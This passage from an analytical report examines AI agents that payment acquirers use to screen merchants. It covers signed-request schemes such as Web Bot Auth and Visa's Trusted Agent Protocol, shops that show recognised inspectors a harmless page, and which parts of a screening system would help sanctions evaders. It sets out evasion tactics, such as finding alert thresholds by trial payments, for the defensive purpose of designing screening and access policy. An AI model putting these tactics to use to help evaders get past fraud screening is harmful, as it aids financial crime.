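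Chen and colleagues add that the design prevents "any harmful operations", which is too strong. The browser is isolated from Ant's computers, but it visits real websites, so if the agent submits a form or pays for a handbag, the effect remains after the browser has gone. Isolation also doesn't stop a page from misleading the model, or the agent from copying confidential details from its task into a stranger's web form. Because isolation protects whoever runs the agent, it would protect an abuser's computer just as well.

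Discarding the browser session destroys evidence of misuse, such as an employee using the agent to test a friend's front shop, unless the company keeps a log elsewhere. Ant's internal monitoring system records how long each task took and how many steps it needed. To investigate misuse, a company would also need to know who ordered the check, which pages the agent opened, what it typed and what it concluded.

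An insider may try to edit such a log. A common protection is to link the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes. The code h for entry number i is:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i)

H is the hash function. Each code depends on the one before it, so if someone alters the third entry, its code and all later ones no longer match. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the company should regularly send the latest one to someone the insider cannot influence, such as an outside auditor. The auditor could then detect a change without reading the entries.

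A log like this shows that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the record was accurate. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) studies how well merchants' websites work for shopping agents. It grades evidence of a shop's terms by source, distinguishing an agent's own record from a statement signed by the merchant, an independent witness's record and the payment processor's data. The source also matters when a merchant appeals. A screenshot from the acquirer's own agent comes from one party to the dispute, so the acquirer would have a stronger case if an independent service had captured the page at the same time.

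Permissions and logs are the best technical defence against an insider, because the employer controls the agent. They also help against an outsider who hijacks the agent with a deceptive page, since an agent that can't make payments or approve merchants can do limited harm. But a screening company's rules don't apply to an abuser who runs a separate agent on a hosted or open-weight model.

### How a signed request identifies an agent

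Websites usually recognise automated visitors by their network address and their user-agent string, a line of text in which the visitor names its software. Anyone can copy the text, and the addresses often belong to cloud companies that rent them to many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a more reliable method, known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, and Major works at Google.

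The method uses a pair of digital keys. The private key creates signatures and the public key checks them, but nobody can practically work out the private key from the public one. For an acquirer's agent, the process would be as follows:

1. The acquirer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs the name of the website, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature starts and expires. It sends the signature with the request.
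3. The website reads the address and downloads the public key, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. The website uses the key to check that the signature matches the request and has not expired.
5. The website applies its own policy. It may admit the agent, limit how many pages it can open, block it or show it something different.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with a key published at that address. Meunier and Major stress that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major designed the method for honest agents whose operators want websites to recognise them, and they warn websites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, since most web requests have none.

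The signature also identifies the agent's provider rather than its user. Meunier and Major propose that providers sign their agents' requests, and advise against keys tied to individual people because websites could use them for tracking. If an analyst and a card thief used the same hosted agent, a shop could therefore receive the same signature from both. The shop could report the thief's visits to the provider, which could look up the account. Identification is much more useful when the provider also monitors its users.

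Someone who intercepts a signature may be able to reuse it. In its simplest form, the signature covers the website but not the page, so it works for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and an operator can limit a signature to one page. A stolen private key is more serious because the draft provides no way to revoke it immediately. The operator can remove the matching public key from its address, but websites may still accept signatures made with the stolen key until their copies of the public key expire, which takes a day in the draft's example.

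### Four schemes compared

Web Bot Auth only identifies an agent. Payment companies have built other schemes that shops can use to check whether a card network has approved the agent and what the customer has allowed it to buy.

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It said that shops' bot detection could block legitimate shopping agents, and that shops needed to know which consumer was behind an agent. According to VentureBeat, Visa vets the agents and gives each approved one its own signing key. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes the shop's main task as checking the signature.

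A company such as Cloudflare can do this for the shop. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* lists seven checks Cloudflare performs. It confirms that the request has a signature, finds the agent's public key in the card network's directory and checks the time limits. It rejects any request whose one-time code it has already seen, which prevents the reuse that a simple Web Bot Auth signature allows. It then reads a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, reconstructs the text the agent signed, and verifies the signature. Mastercard's Agent Pay also builds on Web Bot Auth and has its own directory.

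Lohe and Allen planned a setting that would let all registered agents past a shop's other bot defences. This would be convenient for honest shoppers, but an abuser who gained control of a registered agent would get the same access. The card networks therefore have to vet agents well and remove compromised ones quickly.

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, records what the user authorised. If a user allows an agent to buy a black handbag for up to €100, for example, the agent carries linked, signed credentials that let others check whether the purchase stayed within those limits. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, a shop, a card issuer and someone who settles a dispute may need different parts of the record, and each receives only what it needs.

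Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has a similar purpose. According to its website, it is meant to address how to prove that the user authorized the agent to make a particular purchase, and what happens if the agent misunderstands. AP2 uses two signed documents called mandates. In the handbag example, the Intent Mandate would contain the user's instruction and the Cart Mandate the actual basket. The merchant must also sign the checkout it offers, so there is evidence from both sides if a dispute arises later.

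| Scheme | What it shows a shop | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which published identity signed the request | Working draft from September 2026, intended to become an internet standard |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa has approved the agent, and whether it is browsing or paying | Available since October 2025 |
| Verifiable Intent | That the purchase stays within what the user allowed | Published as a draft, version 0.1, for use in Agent Pay |
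| Agent Payments Protocol | What the user and the merchant each signed | Open protocol, with no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026 |

When Mao and colleagues wrote about AP2, they called it a research proposal. In *Verifiable Intent*, the introduction to its specification, Mastercard invites other organisations to contribute.

Visa's scheme has the most visible commercial backing. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in October that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months. In November, more than 85 companies, including the payment processors Adyen and Worldline, joined a European programme for testing how to recognise trustworthy agents and accept their payments, according to medianet's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer und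 Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026). More than 40 European banks were already taking part.

The industry has not settled on a single scheme. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to become the standard, because that probably won't happen. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on a common framework for card payments by agents. The framework would let the parties to a payment see what the consumer has authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

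The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reported in September that the three companies had launched a "Know-Your-Agent" framework for identifying shopping agents. It should help card networks and digital wallets recognise each other's trusted agents, while each keeps its own risk controls.

For now, these schemes are better at admitting honest agents than at blocking abusive ones. They could make it harder to test stolen cards if shops accepted payments only from registered agents, because a thief's home-made agent would then fail at the checkout. But shops also have to serve people who use ordinary browsers, and a thief's agent can use one too, without any signature. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite studies that found that websites can detect browsing agents because they behave differently from people, but that challenges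 such as CAPTCHAs do not reliably stop them.

Authorisation records have a similar limit. They can show that a purchase matched an instruction signed with the user's credentials, but a criminal who has taken over those credentials can sign instructions too. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also point out that a signed basket does not prove that the agent understood the request.

### When the shop recognises its inspector

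A screening agent that identifies itself warns an illicit shop that it is being screened. If the acquirer's agent signs its requests and the fake handbag shop checks the signatures, the shop can show the acquirer a harmless catalogue and everyone else the scam. Meunier and Major list "providing different content to bots" among the uses of their method. Honest sites can use the same technique for good reasons, such as sending agents a simpler page.

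An illicit shop has to guess whether an unsigned visit comes from the acquirer. In the *TraceScope* test, about 25% of the live phishing sites turned away a standard automated script. If a shop recognised each unsigned visit with that probability, and the acquirer made three visits from unrelated networks, the chance that at least one went unnoticed would be 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The real chance is lower, because a shop that recognises one visit will probably recognise similar ones. If every visit carries the acquirer's signature, the chance falls to zero for any shop that checks for it.

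An agent that identifies itself may also be unable to read the websites of honest shops. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues visited 555 websites of merchants that two payment processors publicly name as clients. They used a simple program and an automated browser, both of which gave their name and operator and did not hide that they were automated. Neither tool could read the home page at 105 of the sites (19%), and the share was 29% among retail sites.

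Some of these sites may not have objected to automation, and those that trust signatures might have admitted more of the two visitors' requests if the requests had been signed. Still, an acquirer whose agent announced itself in this way could fail to read a sizeable share of its honest merchants' sites. It should treat such a failure as missing evidence, not as a sign of fraud.

The law on undeclared agents is unsettled. In a case that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite, a retailer won a temporary court order against a shopping agent that worked inside its users' accounts, but a US federal appeals court lifted the order in August 2026. The main issue was the developer's choice not to announce the agent in its user-agent string. Lifting the order did not grant a general right to browse undeclared. An acquirer is in a better position with its own merchants because it can write unannounced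 inspections into their contracts, but that permission would not extend to a register, a courier or an unrelated shop.

The agent should therefore treat the websites in one check differently. A company register or courier has little reason to deceive an acquirer and may give a recognised agent more reliable access, so the agent can sign its requests there. At the shop, it should also visit as an ordinary customer would. The acquirer could make one signed visit and one unsigned visit, then compare the pages. If the shop shows leather handbags on the signed visit and prescription pills on the unsigned one, that is strong evidence that it is hiding what it sells. Smaller differences are weaker evidence, since many honest sites also send known bots a different page.

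### Identity disclosed to a third party

An acquirer could also identify its agent to a trusted third party but not to the shop. A card network is an obvious candidate because it already has rules for both acquirers and merchants. The acquirer would register an inspection with the network in advance and receive a credential for it. The shop would learn from the credential only that the network knows who is responsible for the visit. If the agent caused trouble, the shop could complain to the network, which could trace the acquirer.

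Web Bot Auth does not provide for this, as Meunier and Major place anonymous authentication outside the scope of their draft. By contrast, a related proposal from the Internet Engineering Task Force, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a public card on which an agent states its identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. An inspector who filled it in honestly would reveal the information that the inspection needs to hide.

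Verifiable Intent's selective disclosure is a closer model, because it gives each participant only the part of a record that it needs. But if only inspectors used anonymous credentials, a shop could still identify them even with the acquirer's name hidden, so ordinary shopping agents would have to use the same kind. If one in 500 visitors with such a credential was an inspector, an illicit shop that hid its scam from all 500 would lose 499 possible victims for each inspector it fooled. This deterrent would be weak until agents brought the shop a substantial share of its customers.

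The credential must also be accurate. In Visa's scheme, an agent's signature indicates to a shop that the agent is acting for a cardholder. If inspectors used the same signature without a cardholder, honest shops would have less reason to trust it. A credential that certified only that the network could trace the visitor would avoid this problem, though shops might give its holders fewer privileges.

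A simpler arrangement could work without a new standard. Before a visit, the acquirer records the shop, the time and the agent's network address, adds a long random number, and sends a hash of this record to an auditor. The auditor learns nothing from the hash, because the random number prevents anyone from guessing the details. If the shop later asks about the visit, the acquirer reveals the record, and the auditor confirms that its hash matches the one it received. This lets an honest shop verify that the visit was an official inspection, without warning illicit shops in advance. However, it does not help the agent get past a shop that blocks unknown bots.

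An outsider who uses a hosted agent can be traced if the provider signs the agent's requests and the shop reports them, but someone running an open-weight model can leave requests unsigned or publish a new key at a new address. A website could refuse every agent it does not know, but it would then also exclude small honest operators, and it would still have to recognise agents that pose as people.

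An insider could do the most damage to covert inspection. A leaked list of the acquirer's network addresses, or of the shops due for a visit, would help illicit merchants prepare as much as any signature from the agent would. The third party's employees could leak the same information for many acquirers at once. Sending the auditor only hashes reduces this risk because the auditor then has no list to leak. The acquirer can also draw its addresses from a large pool, change them often, and show employees only the inspections they are handling.

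## Access to models, data and screening procedures

An acquirer can restrict what its own agent does, but those restrictions don't apply to a copy that someone else runs. A company that builds a screening agent therefore has to decide what to publish, what to share with selected organisations and what to keep to itself.

### What an evader would gain from each part

A company can release the parts of a screening system separately. The weights are the model's parameters. Training trajectories are recordings of successful browsing, which a developer can use to train another model. Labelled cases are past investigations with the correct verdict attached, and risk thresholds are the values at which the system raises an alert. Live data connections supply current records from outside sources, such as sanctions databases.

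| Part | What an evader could do with it | How easily the evader could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the agent unsupervised | Easily, with a general open-weight model |
| Training trajectories | Train a similar agent | Fairly easily, by recording new ones |
| SOPs | Learn what the company checks and what it leaves out | Partly, from public guidance |
| Labelled cases | See which front shops passed, or train an imitation of the detector | With difficulty |
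| Risk thresholds | Stay just below them | Sometimes, by trial and error |
| Live data connections | Look up a front company before a bank does | With difficulty, except for public lists |

Labelled cases, thresholds and live data would help an evader most, because a general model doesn't contain them. Trajectories are much easier to replace. Chen and colleagues made theirs by having Qwen-VL-Max, a general commercial model, operate an open-source browser framework, and then discarding the failed runs. An outsider could do the same for about $100, which is what 2,386 successful runs would cost at the price and accuracy that Stagehand measured for Gemini 3 Flash. The outsider would also need to work out which runs had succeeded.

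A standard operating procedure (SOP) is useful to an evader mainly because it reveals what a check leaves out. In the ship-tracking SOP that Chen and colleagues printed, the agent copies two fields from a tracking site, so a reader can tell that this step does not examine the ship's owner. But many checks have no SOP to leak. Of the 1,070 tasks in the main part of RiskWebWorld, 627 had none, because the situation changes too much or no fixed path leads to the answer.

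The most sensitive labelled cases are the ones the detector got wrong. In the earlier example, the acquirer with 100,000 merchants missed 30 of its 1,000 illicit ones. If it later caught those 30 and filed them with its notes, an evader who obtained the file would have 30 examples of front shops that had passed the check. Researchers would want the same cases because they show where the check needs improvement.

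Keeping a threshold secret helps only if outsiders can't work it out. Arnold points out that an evader could find the threshold by making a series of small payments and noting which of them a bank flags. If the threshold had 100 possible values and the evader learned whether each payment was flagged, seven payments would be enough, because each could halve the remaining range. Banks rarely reveal so much. The law generally forbids them to tell customers that they have reported a suspicion, and they can also vary the threshold or review some payments at random.

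LSEG's *World-Check*, a commercial database for screening and due diligence, covers about 5.8 million organisations and people, and LSEG updates it continuously. A sanctions evader with live access could check whether a proposed director already has an entry, and choose someone else. LSEG delivers the data through an API, which lets a supplier monitor and limit each customer's queries. It also delivers the data as bulk files, which a customer can search unobserved. In 2024, hackers obtained a copy of World-Check from a third party's system.

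The parts of a screening system are more useful to an evader in combination. To test a front shop offline, an evader needs a model, the standard operating procedure, the thresholds and preferably the data. If a company publishes its weights but keeps its thresholds and data private, the evader's copy will often give different results from the real system. Withholding only the weights protects much less, because the evader could use a general model instead.

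### Two releases from Ant International

Ant's two papers take different approaches to release, although many of the same people wrote them.

| | RISK | RiskWebWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Public, at an address in the paper | Promised for "the near future" in April 2026 |
| Data | None linked on Hugging Face in April 2026 | On application, after a qualification review |
| Trained weights | None linked on Hugging Face in April 2026 | Not covered by the release policy |
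| Ethics statement | Data sources, privacy and licences | Privacy, isolated browsers and the choice of tasks |

In the ethics statement for RISK, Chen and colleagues say they took their data from public websites and included no personal information, but they do not discuss whether someone could use the agent for fraud. Writing a paragraph on misuse would have made the team consider which parts to publish, though it would not have stopped anyone from downloading the code.

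RiskWebWorld is more restrictive because its tasks come from Ant's working systems and contain private and commercial information. Applicants for the full dataset must pass a "rigorous qualification review". Chen and colleagues say the review is meant to keep private information secure, but they give no criteria for it. Reviewers screening for misuse would also have to ask how applicants plan to use the data, since a well-organised evader might have excellent data security.

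The paper also says the tasks were designed to avoid scenarios that could help malicious activity. Excluding openly criminal tasks keeps instructions for crime out of the dataset, but an agent trained on the remaining tasks still learns browsing skills that can be misused.

The review also does little to prevent someone from training a similar agent. In Ant's reinforcement learning, a general open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, graded each run using the task, the agent's actions and its final answer. An outsider with the code could therefore write new tasks and use the same grader without needing Ant's labelled answers. The paper already contains the agents' standing instructions, the reward formula and the sample SOP. The review mainly protects the real cases and the remaining SOPs, which are the parts most worth protecting.

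It is less clear whether people can download the models and data from Chen and colleagues' RISK paper. A copy of the paper's Hugging Face page from April 2026 listed neither. Hugging Face is the main site for sharing models, but its paper pages list only uploads that cite the paper, so the files could exist elsewhere. An evader who wanted the trained RISK agent might have to repeat the training.

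General alternatives are easy to find. Hugging Face hosts two sizes of ritzzai's *GUI-R1*, a model for operating screens, and ritzzai also lists a dataset of about 44,200 examples. Chen and colleagues used data from this project in their training. But the larger GUI-R1 completed none of Chen and colleagues' multi-step screening tasks, so an abuser would do much better with a large general model such as Qwen3-VL-235B.

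### Vetted access in cybersecurity

Some AI developers give selected users access to abilities that they withhold from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations that build or maintain important software. In June, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

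OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, is open to more people. Individual security professionals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for their teams. Approved users face fewer of the safeguards that might block legitimate security work. In April, OpenAI gave users who pass further checks access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less of this work.

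Both programmes control access to a model's skill, which makes sense when freely available models lack that skill. In Chen and colleagues' tests of merchant screening, however, the best open-weight model did almost as well as the best hosted one. Requiring approval to use a screening model would therefore delay acquirers, while evaders could immediately download a model with almost the same ability.

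Vetting is more useful for labelled cases, standard operating procedures and data connections. A shared collection of cases could be open to vetted banks, acquirers, payment facilitators and university researchers. Banks would be easy to check because regulators already license them. Small payment companies and consultancies would be harder, since a sanctions evader who owns several shell companies could apply through one of them.

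Suppose 1,000 organisations apply, of which 10 are fronts, and the review rejects 90% of the fronts and 5% of the honest applicants. The review would turn away about 50 honest organisations and still admit one front. That front could copy the whole collection if members were allowed to download it. It would learn much less if members could only send a model to the operator's server and receive the model's error rate, and the operator would have a record of the front's requests.

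A larger programme is also more likely to leak data. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking the data in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 11% with 12 members and 63% with 100. Glasswing could start with a fairly small group because a few organisations maintain much of the world's most important software. Thousands of banks and payment companies do screening, so a programme that reached most of them could not reliably keep a downloadable file secret.

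The operator could put a different set of a few invented cases in each member's copy, so that it could trace a leaked file to the member that lost it. This would discourage carelessness and help an investigation, though it could not recover the file. Members would still have to watch their own employees, because a dishonest employee could gain access through an honest bank that passed the review.

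### The case for open release

Secrecy also hinders defenders. A large payment company can collect its own cases and train its own agent, but a small bank often cannot. Some banks, like Huyut's in Türkiye, also need a model they can run themselves.

Chen and colleagues trained a small agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, on screening tasks using only eight processors and 32 browsers running in parallel. A medium-sized payment company could afford this equipment, but would also need the code and suitable tasks. An abuser could train an agent the same way, but would have less reason to, because the best open-weight general models score higher without such training.

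Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Anyone with the evaluation code and run records could quickly settle whether RISK's reported success rate counts only completed tasks. Outside researchers could also test whether an agent wrongly flags honest shops with cheap websites or poor translations. A company has less incentive to investigate these errors because the merchants bear most of the harm.

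According to Arnold, banks could all improve if they shared their detection methods and known weaknesses, but each keeps this information secret for fear that an evader might obtain it. Privacy law also limits sharing. In Arnold's example, a bank in Singapore cannot train its model on a London bank's transactions, so each bank sees only part of a network that operates in both cities.

Some evidence suggests that a wider view of payments helps to detect crime. Arnold cites Project Hertha, in which the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements tested models that analyse patterns across a whole payment system. These models were 26% better at identifying previously unseen criminal behaviour. The project used simulated payments, so the gain in a real system could be smaller.

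Arnold also argues that evaders have an advantage because they can ignore privacy and train models on leaked financial records and criminal forums. This is possible, but the evaders in the published cases used general models instead of training their own. There is better evidence that defenders lack shared data than that evaders have plenty of it.

Because a company cannot take back what others have downloaded, it could begin by publishing its code and error rates while keeping recent cases private. Releasing older cases is a reasonable compromise. They can still help defenders, as ScamNet's results with old training data suggest, but an evader would learn less from them about current thresholds and procedures. The company would still have to remove personal details and any case that reveals a weakness it has not fixed.

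### Which rules are law

Few binding rules cover the release of a screening agent. The table lists these rules separately from voluntary guidance and the proposals in Arnold's paper.

| Measure | Status | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Law, with an exception for fraud detection | Developers and users of high-risk systems |
| US export controls on AI models | Law, used against two Anthropic models in June 2026 | The developer and its customers |
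| US guidance on misuse of dual-use models | Voluntary draft | Developers that follow it |
| US security profile for AI | Voluntary | Companies that adopt it |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Arnold's proposal | Cloud providers and their honest customers |
| Know-your-API standards | Arnold's proposal | Banks and agent developers |
| Safe harbours for unexplained models | Arnold's proposal | Customers who are wrongly flagged |
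| Shared data enclave | Arnold's proposal | Governments, banks and the people in the data |
| Compulsory attack tests | Arnold's proposal | Large financial institutions |
| Automatic stops for rapid transfers | Arnold's proposal | Payment systems and delayed customers |

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk and need documentation, human oversight and other safeguards, but the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The Act also bans using AI to predict from a person's profile alone whether they will commit a crime. According to its introductory text, this ban does not cover estimating the likelihood of fraud by companies from suspicious transactions. The strictest rules therefore usually don't apply to a merchant-screening agent, but they could if a bank also used the agent's report on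 a self-employed trader to decide on a loan.

The ban has applied since February 2025. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay makes little difference to a fraud-detection system that the duties do not cover. The anti-money-laundering rules that start in July 2027 require meaningful human intervention and will affect a bank's screening agent more directly.

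Arnold criticises the AI Act for focusing on the harms of legitimate AI and offering little against malicious use. This is largely fair for sanctions evasion, since an evader will not register a system or document it. However, the Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, which can include misuse. Arnold also worries that EU rules may discourage banks from building defensive AI. The Act's exception for fraud detection makes it a less likely obstacle than data-protection law.

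The United States has no comprehensive AI law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. The draft advises developers to consider before release how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, protect the weights from theft and watch for misuse after release. It mainly covers severe threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the same steps would suit a screening agent. A developer who followed them would produce the misuse analysis that RISK's ethics statement lacks.

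A separate NIST document, the Cyber AI Profile, covers attacks on AI systems, including inputs designed to deceive a model and attempts to copy it. Arnold points out that because the profile is voluntary, only some financial institutions will adopt it. An evader could test several institutions and use the weakest one.

The US government can also restrict a model directly. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Just Security, which published Egan's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), called the controls "unprecedented". The controls show that a government can cut off a hosted model within days, but such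 an order could not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Arnold's proposals

Arnold would require cloud companies to verify customers who rent enough computing power to run networks of AI agents. Arnold reasons that large-scale evasion needs a lot of computing, so cloud providers could notice evaders whom banks miss. The US Commerce Department proposed a related rule for foreign cloud customers in January 2024.

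Such checks would make it harder to run many copies of a large model anonymously. They would do little to stop people from running a small agent such as GUI-Owl, which can run on a consumer graphics card. Even training Ant's agents took only eight processors, which fit in a single server. If the rule covered machines of that size, cloud providers would have to check many ordinary businesses. Sanctions evaders could also rent servers through shell companies, which they already use to open bank accounts.

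Know-your-API standards would apply when an agent connects to a financial service through an API. In Arnold's example, the agent would need an identity token linked to a verified individual. Web Bot Auth usually identifies only the agent's provider. Meunier and Major's privacy objection to keys tied to individuals is weaker at a bank, which already knows its account holders. The token would help investigators find out who was responsible for a payment. The requirement would not affect an agent that only reads public registers and shop pages, and a criminal could still recruit someone to obtain a token.

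A safe harbour would protect banks from penalties when they use a model whose decisions they cannot explain. Arnold argues that such models detect complex evasion better than fixed rules, and that banks avoid them because regulators expect explanations. The safe harbour would have to be consistent with national law and limit privacy risks. Honest customers would still find it harder to challenge a mistake if nobody could tell them the reason for it. A regulator could reduce this problem by protecting only banks that publish their error rates and have a person decide appeals.

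The proposed National Security Data Enclave is meant to solve the problem of the banks in Singapore and London. Banks would pool transactions from several countries in an isolated system, with customers' names replaced by codes. They could use the data only to train models to detect the financing of weapons programmes, and would be exempt from ordinary privacy liability when doing so. US law already lets financial institutions voluntarily share information about suspected money laundering, but an enclave would include the transactions of many people whom nobody suspects. Replacing their names gives them limited protection, because a distinctive series of payments can identify a person. The pool would also be more valuable to an evader than any single bank's records, so it would make sense to let banks train models inside the enclave and take out only the finished model. Even then, someone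 would have to check that the model had not memorised individual records.

Arnold also wants certified outside testers to regularly attack the screening systems of large financial institutions, using AI to find weaknesses. This proposal addresses repeated testing by evaders more directly than the others do. The testers could give one team an offline copy of a screening system and measure how often the shops that passed the copy also passed the real system. The institutions would pay for the tests, and the reports would need strict protection because they would describe working attacks.

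Arnold would limit the duty to institutions above a certain size. This spares small banks the expense, but it conflicts with the argument that evaders look for the weakest institution. A cheaper test, perhaps shared by several small banks, would partly solve this problem. Many small banks buy the same screening software, so the supplier could pay for one test and pass the improvements to all its customers.

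Central banks and payment regulators would also test circuit breakers, which stop a chain of API transfers when it becomes too complex too quickly. Arnold's example is money that moves through 10 jurisdictions in 10 seconds. The rule would do little harm to honest customers, because few of them make such transfers and a person would review each stopped chain. It would catch only evaders who depend on speed, so it would not stop the single payments that A7's sub-agents make to suppliers.
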